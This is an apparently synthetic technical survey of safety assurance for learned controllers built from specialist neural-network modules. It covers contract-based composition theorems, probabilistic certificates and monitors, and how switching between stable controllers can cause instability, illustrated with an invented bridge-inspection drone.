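# Safety assurance of learned control policies built from specialist modules

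## What a modular learned controller is and what it means to assure it

A modular learned controller is a control system for an aircraft, vehicle or robot in which several neural networks each handle one part of the job, and another component decides which of them acts at a given moment. Safety assurance is the work of producing good grounds, before and during use, for believing that a machine will not hurt anyone. Engineers have long suspected that a machine built from parts should be easier to assure than one built as a single piece, because inspectors can examine the parts one at a time. Whether this is true of learned controllers depends a good deal on who divided the controller into parts and on what happens at the interfaces between them.

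### The control loop and the policy

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the controller computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (Ly, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that runs this loop 50 times a second. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses a model of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which the loop runs once a second.

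The policy is the learned rule that turns what the machine senses into its next action. In the simplest case, it takes the current state x and returns an action u = π(x), and the physics of the machine then produces the next state, x′ = f(x, u). One reading is often not enough (a single camera frame doesn't show speed), so many policies take in a short history. The policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program sets. The humanoid's controller has about 2.4 million weights.

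In reinforcement learning, the training program lets the policy act, usually in simulation, scores what happens, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers write the scoring formula, called the reward. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (Turrisi, Pali and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot trained to keep walking after the motors in a leg fail, using a reward of 21 terms. One term is exp(−‖v* − v‖²/0.05), where v* is the commanded velocity and v the actual one. It equals 1 when the two agree and falls to 0.45 when the error is 0.2 metres per second. Other terms subtract points for motor torque or sliding feet. The reward for holding the body at a set height applies only while fewer than two legs have failed, since a robot with two failed legs has to drag itself. None of these terms is a safety requirement.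 The formula penalises knocks to the robot's trunk, but training will still favour a faster policy that causes some knocks if its total score is higher.

Imitation learning trains a policy, without needing a reward, to reproduce the action that a human or machine demonstrator took in each recorded situation. In *Generalist AI Control*, Agyei and Sarhadi (2026) trained one network to copy conventional controllers, using 314,630 demonstrations that those controllers produced from 25 systems, including underwater vehicles and chemical processes.

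### A running example

Suppose a company flies a drone that inspects bridges. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The drone's controller contains three specialists, each a policy trained for one part of the job. The cruise specialist flies the drone between sites, the inspection specialist holds it two metres from the structure while a camera records, and the landing specialist lands it. A selector decides which specialist acts. A hand-over is the moment when control passes from one specialist to another. An ordinary flight has three hand-overs: cruise to inspection, inspection to cruise, and cruise to landing.

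The drone also carries a monitor, which checks distance to the structure, speed and battery charge twenty times a second. If a check fails, a fallback takes over from the specialists. The fallback is a short conventional program that descends slowly and lands the drone wherever it is. The monitor, the fallback and the rule for switching between the specialists and the fallback make up a guard. Engineers can sometimes prove things about the guard that they cannot prove about the specialists. The drone's operational domain is the set of conditions the company designed it for, which are daylight, winds below ten metres per second and sites with nobody underneath.

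### Where the lines fall

The drone's designers divided the task by phase. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) does the same with a labyrinth, some of whose rooms contain lava, and gives each room its own specialist. It defines a specialist by four things: the set of states in which it may start, the set in which it should finish, a time limit, and the policy meant to take it from the first set to the second. With this definition, an engineer can replace a vague job ("cross this room") with a testable quantity, the probability of reaching the finishing set in time from any permitted start. A promise about that probability is called a contract.

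ACAS Xu divides its task by region of operating conditions. Each of its 45 small networks recommends a turn or no turn. Which network runs depends on the previous recommendation (five possibilities) and the seconds until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Ly and colleagues' humanoid has five specialists, one each for rough ground, stairs up, stairs down, gaps and hurdles. In Turrisi and colleagues' robot, the relevant condition is the state of the robot itself, and each specialist handles a particular pattern of failed legs.

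How the selector identifies the current region matters at least as much as the map of regions. In ACAS Xu, the selector looks up two quantities in a table. The humanoid's selector has to infer the terrain from a sensed height map, using a trained classifier network that is right 97.1% of the time on held-out data. If that rate carried over to operation, 50 decisions a second would produce about 1.5 wrong selections per second on average, though the errors would probably cluster on ambiguous ground. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism stops a specialist at the right moment. An assurance argument for a real machine has to identify that mechanism and include its error rate.

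When a controller is divided by function, by contrast, all the parts work at every step. The four-legged robot has one network that estimates its velocity, another that diagnoses failed legs, and a policy that uses both results to move the joints. An error in the velocity estimate therefore passes directly to the policy. The same robot's controller is also divided by condition, but its specialists are not fully separate, because they all receive sensor readings processed by a shared encoder, the front part of the network. A fault in the encoder affects every specialist at once, which is one way coincident failure can occur.

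Engineers can also let training determine how to divide a task among modules. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained a set of small "expert" networks together with a "gating" network that learned which expert should handle which case. They wanted to reduce the interference that occurs when one network learns several subtasks and adjustments for one disturb what it has learned for another. If training compares the desired output with a blend of all the experts' outputs, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, so the experts come to depend on one another. Jacobs and colleagues instead computed each expert's error separately and weighted the errors by the gate's probabilities. This made the experts compete, and the system tended to assign each case to a single expert.

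The test was vowel recognition, which involved neither control nor safety. The mixtures and the single networks both classified 90% of the test cases correctly, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data. In every run, the mixture started with four or eight experts and ended up using only two or three. *Learning piecewise control strategies in a modular neural network architecture* (Jacobs and Jordan, 1993) applied the method to control, with a different network learning the control law for each region of the machine's parameter space.

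A learned division of the task among experts may not match one a person would choose. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the division depended strongly on the information supplied to the gate. *Quadruped Agile Locomotion* (2026) reports a walking robot whose experts were each in use for between 6.5% and 41.4% of the time steps, most of them in a regular rhythm, which may mean that they had specialised in portions of the stride. Divisions like these make assurance difficult. An inspector can check whether a landing specialist lands, but it is much harder to say what "expert 6" should do, so there is no requirement to test it against.

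### Picking one specialist or blending several

A hard selector lets one specialist control the machine at a time, while a soft selector gives each specialist a weight and blends their outputs. If the drone's cruise specialist outputs six metres per second, its inspection specialist outputs zero, and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the blended command is 4.2 metres per second. Hard selection is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Ly and colleagues can use the same trained classifier for hard or soft selection.

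"Blending" covers two operations. The humanoid's soft mode averages the specialists' actions, so the robot may do something that no specialist proposed. When policies return probabilities, a mixture can instead average the probabilities and then draw one action, which is always an action that at least one specialist gave a nonzero probability. *Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defends this second operation on the grounds that hard selection is brittle where a wrong choice is irreversible, and that the other specialists can compensate for one that has wrongly ruled out a crucial step. The setting there is a search for controllers, where keeping an option open does little harm, whereas a drone two metres from a bridge has less room to keep options open.

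D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAC-MoE* that in a plain switching controller, the selector and the specialists are separate, and each specialist is trained alone on its own condition. They instead train the selector and all the specialists together and blend the specialists' outputs. Joint training lets the specialists learn to work together, but it makes testing one specialist alone less informative, because that specialist never had to do the job alone. Hard selection among separately trained specialists leaves the clearest record of which one was in command, but it also produces the most abrupt hand-overs.

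### Safety, reliability and their units

In engineering, safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and reliability is the probability that a system does its specified job for a specified time. A reliable drone can still be dangerous if it follows its flight plan perfectly into a power line missing from the plan. A drone that never takes off is safe but useless.

Engineers measure failure either as dangerous failures per hour or as the probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, base the choice on how often a function has to act. Dangerous failures per hour suits a function that works constantly, such as railway signalling or the drone's cruise specialist. The drone's fallback is idle until it is needed, and a defect in it can stay hidden and harmless until then, so the probability of failure on demand is more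 useful.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, convert a failure probability per demand into an hourly rate of hazardous events by multiplying it by the rate of demands. Suppose the drone's monitor calls on the fallback once in 50 flight hours and the fallback fails once in 1,000 calls. The rate is then 0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous events per hour, or one in 50,000 flight hours. IEC 61511, a standard for the process industries, grades safety functions from level 1 up to level 4. Level 2 covers 10⁻² down to 10⁻³ failures per demand, and level 1 on the hourly scale covers 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁶. By that standard, this hypothetical fallback reaches level 2 if its maker counts by demand but misses even level 1 if its maker counts by the hour. The standard permits either measure for functions that act on demand more than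 once a year, and Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it gives no guidance on choosing between them.

These units suit hardware that breaks. In the white paper's worked example, a pressure-relief function develops undetected dangerous faults at a rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a test every 2,439 hours holds its average failure probability at 5 in 1,000 (the fault rate times half the test interval). A network with fixed weights instead gives the same bad output every time it receives the same problematic input, so periodic testing does not reset its failure probability as it does for hardware. A policy's failure rate reflects how often it encounters inputs it handles badly, and the rate holds only for conditions like those in which it was measured.

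In most research on neural networks, verification means proving that a stated property holds in every case within a stated set, whereas testing tries only some of the cases. Aviation authorities use "verification" more broadly, to include tests and reviews. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the rules for its use. These rules are stricter when a failure could do more harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

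### The trouble with one large network

Conventional software has a specification, and an engineer can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. Neary and colleagues observe that many reinforcement-learning methods deliver only the policy and an estimate of how much reward it will collect, which gives an inspector very little to check. In *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, Biondi, Nesti and colleagues report that proof methods did not scale to the networks in real use when they wrote, around 2019. They add that test coverage, which measures how much of a program's code a set of tests has exercised, does not carry over directly to networks, and that changing a few pixels in an image can fool a network that handles ordinary images well. They propose leaving the large networks out of certification and relying on a guard instead.

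Retraining a single network is also a problem, because every weight may affect every behaviour. A repair to the drone's landing could change how it cruises, so the old test results for cruising can no longer be relied on. With separate specialists, retraining the landing specialist leaves the cruise specialist's weights unchanged. This is a solid advantage of modularity, but a limited one, because the repaired landing specialist may need to take over the drone at a different height or speed than before.

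### From one output to the whole machine

Much of the early work on verifying ACAS Xu concerned properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network commands a turn." Such a property relates the network's input to its output at a single moment. Bak and Tran object that proving it does not establish that the system will avoid collisions, which is its purpose. The aircraft takes time to turn, and a second later the controller may issue a different command. Safety here is a property of the closed loop, in which the controller and the aircraft act on each other over time. In Bak and Tran's formulation, no sequence of one-second steps may lead from outside the system's operating range, about ten nautical miles, to a state in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

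In imitation learning, a policy can produce accurate individual outputs and still control the machine badly. Training measures how closely the policy copies the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator visited. Once the policy is in control, a small error moves the machine slightly off that path, where its next error may be larger. If deviations grew by 5% per step (an invented figure), they would be about 130 times larger after 100 steps, which is two seconds for the humanoid. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially even when the machine naturally settles after a disturbance and the demonstrator is smooth and consistent. The theorem applies to smooth policies with simple randomness on a family of hard problems, so it does not imply that every imitator drifts. *Action Chunking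 and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices prevent exponential growth under suitable conditions, though their benefit does not show in the accuracy of a single output. The first is executing several actions in a row before consulting the sensors again, which works if the machine is stable by itself. The second is disturbing the demonstrator during recording so that the data include recoveries.

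A modular controller adds a second gap, between evidence about the parts and evidence about the whole. For example, the drone's landing specialist might pass 10,000 simulated landings that all began from a hover. If the selector then hands over to it at twelve metres per second, those landings are not evidence that it will land safely.

Ly and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison. They tested their humanoid 20 times on each of five stretches of terrain, starting fresh each time, and then 20 times on all five in sequence. In the separate tests, the robot succeeded all 20 times on four of the stretches and 18 times on the hurdles. It also completed the full course 18 times, as multiplying the separate success rates would predict. But only one of its two falls on the full course was at the hurdles. The other was 41 metres in, among scattered obstacles, on a stretch where it had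 never fallen when it started there.

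## Theorems that derive the safety of the whole from contracts between the parts

A single fall is weak evidence, but Ly and colleagues' humanoid may have fallen because it reached the scattered obstacles in a state, slightly too fast or off balance, that none of the separate tests included. Several groups have proved theorems that rule out this kind of failure. Roughly, if every specialist does its job from every state in which it could receive control, then the whole machine does its job too. The proofs are short and sound, but it is hard to show that a particular set of neural networks meets this condition.

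### Chaining preconditions and postconditions

The simplest version involves no probabilities. Each specialist i has a precondition Pᵢ, the set of states in which it may take control, and a postcondition Qᵢ, the set of states in which it gives control up. Suppose that two conditions hold:

1. From any state in Pᵢ, specialist i brings the machine into Qᵢ within a time limit Tᵢ, and the machine stays safe on the way.
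2. Whenever specialist j may follow specialist i, Qᵢ lies entirely inside Pⱼ.

Then a machine that starts in the precondition of its first specialist stays safe through any permitted sequence, however long. The proof is by induction on the number of specialists that have run. The first starts in its precondition, so by condition 1 it runs safely and ends in its postcondition. If n specialists have run safely and the last ended in its postcondition, then by condition 2 the machine is in the precondition of the next specialist, which by condition 1 also runs safely and ends in its postcondition. The whole run takes at most the sum of the time limits.

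Suppose the bridge-inspection drone's landing specialist accepts any speed below two metres per second, and its cruise specialist finishes below one metre per second. A hand-over at twelve metres per second can then happen only if the cruise specialist breaks its contract. If the cruise specialist instead finishes at anything up to three metres per second, condition 2 fails, and the engineers have to train the cruise specialist to slow down more or the landing specialist to cope with higher speeds.

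The sets have to cover every quantity that matters, including easily forgotten ones such as battery charge. If the inspection specialist needs a battery at least 40% full and each trip between sites uses some charge, no postcondition can guarantee that the drone will always have enough charge for another inspection. The induction correctly fails after a few sites, and the engineers have to limit the number of trips or add a specialist that recharges the battery.

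*Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) adapts the rule from Hoare logic, a classical method of proving computer programs correct one piece at a time, and applies it to a simulated racing car. If five specialists may follow one another in any order, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of ten, and the rule covers all of them with five proofs about specialists and 25 checks that one set lies inside another.

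Dividing the run also limits the build-up of approximation error. Verification programs usually cannot compute exactly which states a machine might reach, so they compute a larger set that is certain to contain them. The excess grows with every step, and over a long run the set becomes too large to prove anything. If the computed set still fits inside the postcondition at a hand-over, the program can start again from the postcondition.

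In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) combine trained controllers, each of which steers towards one region, without fixing their postconditions in advance. The task is written in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about order, such as "visit regions 1 to 4 in any order, but stay out of region 4 until you have visited region 1". Their program translates the task into an automaton, a diagram of the stages of progress, where each arrow is a subtask that requires reaching some states while avoiding others. It then searches for a route through the diagram. At each arrow, it computes a set containing every state the machine could be in, checks that the set contains none of the states to be avoided, and uses it as the starting set for the next controller.

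This way no controller has to handle entry states that cannot arise on the chosen route. But the proof holds only for that route. If two routes lead to the same stage, the program must copy the stage and check each copy with its own starting set, whereas Ivanov and colleagues can reuse one proof per specialist, whatever order the specialists run in. The method also requires linear equations of motion and tasks that end, and the second condition rules out standing requirements such as "always return to base when the battery is low". Wang and colleagues demonstrated it on navigation tasks for aerial vehicles.

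### Contracts with a probability attached

Few specialists succeed every time, since a gust of wind or a slipping foot can make a good policy fail. Neary and colleagues therefore allow each specialist to fail with some probability. They define a specialist as c = (I, F, T, π), where I is the entry set, F is the exit set, T is the time limit and π is the policy. Let σ(s) be the probability that π, started in state s, reaches F within time T. The contract requires that σ(s) ≥ p for every state s in I.

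A collection of specialists is called composable if each specialist's exit set lies either entirely inside or entirely outside every other specialist's entry set. If an exit set were only partly inside an entry set, a specialist could finish its job correctly but leave the machine in a state where the intended successor is not allowed to start. In a composable collection, a specialist has the same possible successors wherever in its exit set it finishes.

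Neary and colleagues simplify the problem by grouping all machine states from which the same specialists can start, and treating each group as a single state of a Markov decision process. In such a process, the next state depends, with known probabilities, only on the present state and the choice made there. Their model leaves out physics and treats the specialists as the choices. Choosing specialist c leads to the group containing its exit set with probability p, and to a failure state with probability 1 − p.

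The theorem is that, if every specialist meets its contract, then for any selector

P(the machine reaches its target) ≥ P(the model reaches its goal).

To prove it, Neary and colleagues write the right-hand side as a sum over all routes to the goal and show, again by induction, that the machine completes each route with at least the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the claim holds up to some hand-over. The next specialist takes over in one of its entry states, and which one depends on everything that happened before. If it starts in state s with probability α(s), its overall chance of success is the average Σ α(s)σ(s). Every σ(s) is at least p, so the average is at least p whatever α is. Multiplying the bound for the route so far by p extends the claim by one specialist. Distinct routes cannot both happen in the same run, so their probabilities add.

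Multiplying probabilities usually requires assuming that the events are independent. This proof does not need that assumption because the bound p holds at every entry state, so nothing in the machine's history can lower the next specialist's chance of success below p. However, the "state" must include everything that affects the outcome. For example, a dirty lens on the drone's camera would hurt both inspection and landing. The product of their success rates remains a valid bound only if each contract holds with a dirty lens, or if the entry sets exclude dirty lenses and something ensures that the lens is clean.

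If the success probability is 0.99 in each of five rooms, the probability of succeeding in all five is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. A target of 0.95 over five rooms requires 0.95^(1/5), or about 0.990, from each, and over 20 rooms it requires about 0.997. When failure probabilities are small, it is easier to add them. If five specialists each fail once in 100 runs, at least one of them fails in at most about five runs in 100. If the drone's makers will accept one failed flight in 100,000, and a flight consists of cruise, inspection, cruise and landing, then each stage can have about 2.5 failures per million. Running out of time also counts as failure, so the bound may considerably overstate the danger of a crash.

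### Sending the training where it is needed

A designer can also use the same model to derive targets for the specialists from a target for the whole task. The designer supplies this overall target and the entry and exit sets, and an optimiser looks for the smallest values of p for which some route through the model meets the target. Specialists not on that route get a target of zero, so the program doesn't train them.

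Next, the program picks a specialist that falls short of its target, trains it for a while, estimates its success rate from trial runs, and solves the optimisation again. The estimate becomes a lower bound on the specialist's target, since there is no point in planning for less than the specialist already achieves. Once the specialist has used up its training budget, the estimate also becomes an upper bound, and the optimiser may have to find another route. The loop stops when the predicted success rate for the whole task exceeds the required rate or when no route can reach it.

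Neary and colleagues first tried this on a grid labyrinth with 12 specialists, a target success rate of 0.95 for the whole system, and a 10% chance that any action would be replaced by a different one. The optimiser first chose the shortest route to the goal, through the rooms with lava, which required a success rate of 0.97 in the upper lava room. After 500,000 training steps the specialist for that room had reached only 0.88, so the optimiser switched to a longer route that avoided the lava and used five specialists with targets of 0.99 each. These met their targets, and the success rate of the whole system exceeded 0.95. Throughout training, the success rates the model predicted stayed close to those measured by running the whole system.

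In a second version, the policies saw only small colour images of their surroundings. The specialist for the upper lava room did better, at 0.94, but the model predicted 0.91 for the whole task and the optimiser again changed the route. In a third version, the policies had to roll a ball through the labyrinth in a physics simulator. The entry and exit sets limited both the ball's position and its speed (to half a metre per second), the kind of condition the drone's landing specialist needs.

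The specialists also needed much less training than a single network. On the grid, they took fewer than two million steps, compared with roughly 30 million for a single network. With the rolling ball, they took 450,000 steps, while a single network was still failing after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the designers had specified for the specialists where each subtask began and ended. The difference in training also has little bearing on safety.

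The reuse experiment matters more for assurance. Neary and colleagues built four labyrinths by arranging the same six rooms in different ways. Each policy observed the ball's position relative to the start of its room, so it could work wherever that room appeared. The first labyrinth took three specialists and 150,000 training steps. The second reused two of those specialists and needed one new specialist, and its measured success rate matched the prediction. Before the ball had moved in the fourth labyrinth, the program found a route made entirely of existing specialists and calculated that they would meet the 0.95 target.

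If a calculation like this could be trusted on real machines, a manufacturer could approve a new mission without repeating every test. But the rooms in the labyrinths were exact copies, whereas no two bridges are identical. A contract proved or measured at one bridge applies to another only if its entry set and its model of the surroundings cover both bridges.

### Sampled entry states and the worst one

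The theorem requires p to hold at the worst entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimated it by running each grid specialist 300 times from randomly drawn entry states, which measures the average over the entry set. This difference can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if a specialist has 100 possible entry states and always succeeds from 99 of them but always fails from the last, random trials will put its success rate near 0.99. If the specialist before it always finishes in the one bad state, the pair fails every time, even though both specialists tested well and every exit state of the first is in the entry set of the second.

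Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the lower bound are rough, particularly for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states. The close match between predicted and measured success suggests that their labyrinths contained no trap of this kind. But that evidence comes from running the whole system, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary. The estimates also have sampling error. Three failures in 300 runs are compatible with a true success rate of 0.974 per room, which would give only a 0.88 probability of getting through five rooms.

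On a small grid, one could test every entry state many times, but for a machine with continuous positions and speeds, a bound on the worst state requires a proof.

### Certificates that cover the whole entry set

One way to get such a proof is to find a function that behaves like a height on a landscape. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, call theirs a reach-avoid supermartingale. (In probability theory, a supermartingale is a random quantity that never increases on average.) It assigns a number V(x) to every state x, subject to four conditions:

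- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 everywhere in the entry set.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere in the unsafe set.
- Outside the target, wherever V is no higher than 1/(1 − p), it falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step.

If such a function exists, the machine reaches the target without touching an unsafe state with probability at least p. Suppose p is 0.9, so that V is at least 10 in the unsafe states. V then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, plays games that are never in his favour, and cannot go into debt. His chance of ever holding ten dollars is at most one in ten, because otherwise his average holding would exceed the dollar he started with. For the same reason, V has at most a one in ten chance of ever climbing from 1 to 10. If V does not reach 10, the machine must end up in the target, because V cannot keep falling forever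 without becoming negative.

Both the policy and V can be neural networks. A training program produces a candidate for V. A verification program then divides the state space into small cells and checks the conditions on each, using bounds that hold for every state in the cell. Cells that violate a condition go back into training as counterexamples. When the process succeeds, the bound covers every state in the entry set.

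In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues turn these certificates into contracts for a chain of specialists. They divide the task into a graph of subtasks, train a policy and a certificate for each, and multiply the certified probabilities along a path. Because looseness in the bounds compounds when they are multiplied, they also tighten the basic theorem. V can rise by only a limited amount in one step, so the machine needs at least some number N of steps to reach an unsafe state, during which V shrinks on average by a factor γ per step. This lowers the bound on the failure probability from 1/λ to γᴺ/λ, where λ is the value V must reach in the unsafe set. In their example, with λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, the bound falls from 1% to about 0.13%.

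Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a simulated square divided into nine rooms. A point had to cross from one corner to the opposite one without hitting a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. The earlier method, applied to the whole task at once, produced no guarantee. After dividing the task, they certified nine subtasks with bounds between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete path used three policies, certified at 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, and the composed bound was 33.0%.

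The theorem covers a task on which the undivided method failed, but a guaranteed success probability of 33% is useless as a level of safety. The actual probability may be far higher, and none of the runs that Žikelić and colleagues plotted for the three policies hit a wall. The proof does not show whether a policy is mediocre or is good but has a loose certificate. Wang and colleagues had already dismissed lower bounds on the probability of success as impractical for safety-critical use, and a bound of 33% is little evidence against that view. However, their own all-or-nothing guarantee applies to linear systems without random disturbances, a restriction that removes much of the problem's difficulty.

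The division also needed care, because the verification program could not certify a route through the bottom right room, which looked simplest. Every certificate also depends on a known model of the machine's motion and of the noise. Neary and colleagues do not need such a model because they rely on trial runs. At present, then, an engineer can have either a figure like 0.95 based on samples or one like 0.33 based on proof.

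### What survives a change

Separate contracts have a practical advantage when conditions change in one place. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) consider a warehouse robot in the same nine rooms after someone has spilled water in one of them. They assume nothing about how the robot now moves in that room, so it might move normally or get stuck.

Lutz and colleagues reuse the old certificate. If V is at least v everywhere in the affected room, the robot enters that room with probability at most 1/v. Even if every such visit ends in failure, the robot still succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/v, or with the original bound if that is lower. In their example, a policy certified at 0.88 for moving between two other rooms keeps a guarantee of 0.70. If V falls below 1 anywhere in the affected room, no guarantee remains. They prove that no better bound can be derived from the same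 certificate without more information about the change.

Once each policy has its new bound, a standard shortest-path program finds the path whose bounds have the largest product. In the example, the original path ran through the wet room, and the path's guarantee dropped to zero. The program found another path with bounds of 0.88, 0.84, 0.75 and 0.62, which multiply to about 0.34. No policy or certificate needed retraining.

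Across seven possible locations for the change, the composed bound averaged 0.38. Certifying everything again from scratch gave 0.20 and took about a thousand times as much computation. A new search that started from the old certificates did slightly better than the composed bound, at 0.42. The composed bound was lowest, averaging 0.24, when the change was next to the goal, because both of the final steps then depended on loose certificates. Modularity therefore preserved most of the guarantee with little computation, but the guarantee was already weak before the change.

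Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, combine confidence bounds from trial runs on a sample of tasks into a guarantee for a new task drawn at random from the same unknown distribution. The method requires no entry or exit sets, but its guarantee applies to a randomly drawn task, whereas Neary and colleagues could make a prediction about one particular labyrinth.

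### Knowing when a subtask is over

All of these theorems require the hand-over to happen inside the exit set. Neary and colleagues assume this even in the experiments where the policies see only images. If a real detector got one hand-over in 100 wrong, five hand-overs would reduce the bound of 0.951 to about 0.904, provided the 1% error rate holds for every exit state. The theorems do not cover a selector that can change specialists at any moment, as the humanoid's can 50 times a second. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even when each specialist is stable alone.

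Ivanov and colleagues train one network to recognise which subtask comes next and, for each subtask, another to recognise when it has ended. They allow both kinds of network to make mistakes. For example, a car whose laser scanner reaches five metres may be unable to tell a straight section from a sharp turn that begins beyond that range, so the wrong specialist may drive for a while. Condition 1 then has to hold for the complete controller, even when these networks are wrong.

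This treatment is more realistic but less modular. There are still five proofs, but each now involves the detectors and any specialist they might select by mistake. If engineers retrain the specialist for left turns, the proof for straight sections may no longer hold, because the left-turn specialist sometimes drives there.

### Where the contracts come from

The designer writes the entry and exit sets in the method of Neary and colleagues, and the optimiser supplies only the probabilities. A doorway is an obvious boundary in a labyrinth, but the right set for a walking robot might be a combination of joint angles and speeds too complicated for anyone to write down by hand.

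Ivanov and colleagues generate the sets automatically. They restrict each set to a box, which gives a range for every quantity in the state, and begin with a rough guess. They then run simulations from random states in the boxes to collect two kinds of example. The first kind is a state from which the controller fails, which a precondition must exclude. The second is a pair of states in which one leads to the other, so if a box contains the earlier state, the next box must contain the later one. The program computes the smallest boxes consistent with the examples, simulates again, and repeats. The result is a conjecture based on tests, which a verification program must then prove, so a bad guess wastes time but doesn't produce a false guarantee. In their experiments, they went through the whole procedure three or four times, with different rewards, before the proof succeeded.

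Designers who divide a controller by function need a different kind of contract. A perception network works at every step, so it has no entry or exit set, and its contract must instead limit how wrong it can be. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives that limit from the other components. The example is an aircraft that taxis along the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

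They leave out the network and model the controller and the aircraft as a diagram with finitely many states, in which the estimates can take any value. They mark the states that violate a safety requirement, then work backwards and mark every state from which no estimate could prevent a violation. The weakest assumption is the set of estimate sequences that never lead to a marked state. The modelled aircraft stays safe if and only if the perception system satisfies this assumption.

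The result tolerates some errors. If the aircraft is well to the right of the centre line and pointing further right, the network may report that it is on the line if it gets the heading right, or that it is heading straight if it reports the position as right of the line. In either case the controller correctly turns left. With the coarsest division of the taxiway, the assumption had seven states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates, it had 301 states, compared with 92,709, and took 82 seconds to compute.

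A complete argument must show that the controller and aircraft are safe if the assumption holds, and that the network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove the first claim but consider a proof of the second infeasible, because the network is too large and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. The measurements they give suggest that the second claim is false. In their model of the network's errors, based on 11,108 images, when an aircraft is in the right-hand band of the taxiway, the network places it in the centre band 39.8% of the time.

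They suggest using the assumption as a monitor instead. They compute a stricter version that depends only on the network's estimates, since the aircraft has no independent measurement of its true position. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never violated either safety requirement. But the probability that the monitor would raise an alarm at some point approached 1 as the run grew longer, more slowly for a more accurate network. The modelled system aborts when that happens, so a real aircraft would still need a way to stop safely.

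## How switching and blending can make safe specialists unsafe

The contract theorems do not cover selectors that can switch at any moment or that blend the specialists' commands. Control theorists have long known that combining good controllers in either of these ways can produce a bad one, and they have worked out conditions that prevent this.

### Two stable controllers that diverge together

Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010), in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*, reproduce a small example from the work of the control theorist Michael Branicky. The state is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, which should both be zero. They might be a machine's deviations from its intended position along two axes. Each of two specialists, acting on the machine, produces a motion ẋ = Ax, where the dot means rate of change and

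A₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]], A₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]].

With specialist 1 in charge, for instance, x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂ at the rate −100x₁ − x₂. Both matrices have eigenvalues of about −1 ± 31.6i. The real part, −1, means deviations die away as e^(−t), so each specialist is stable. The imaginary part means the state circles the origin at 31.6 radians per second, completing a quarter turn in 0.05 seconds. Specialist 2's path is stretched to √10, or about 3.16, times as wide as it is tall, and specialist 1's is 3.16 times as tall as it is wide.

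The selector uses specialist 2 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign (the first and third quadrants) and specialist 1 otherwise. Suppose the state starts at (0, 1). Specialist 2 moves it along

x₁ = 3.16 e^(−t) sin(31.6t), x₂ = e^(−t) cos(31.6t),

so after a quarter turn it is at (3.01, 0). Specialist 1 then takes over at the narrow part of its own path and carries the state to (0, −9.05). Every quarter turn multiplies the distance from the origin by √10 × e^(−0.05), or about 3.01. A full turn multiplies it by 82, and one second of this by more than four billion.

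If the selector swaps the quadrants, each quarter turn multiplies the distance by 0.30 instead, and the machine settles far faster than it would under either specialist alone. Both machines use the same specialists and switch equally often, so an engineer cannot tell from the specialists' test results which machine will settle and which will become unstable.

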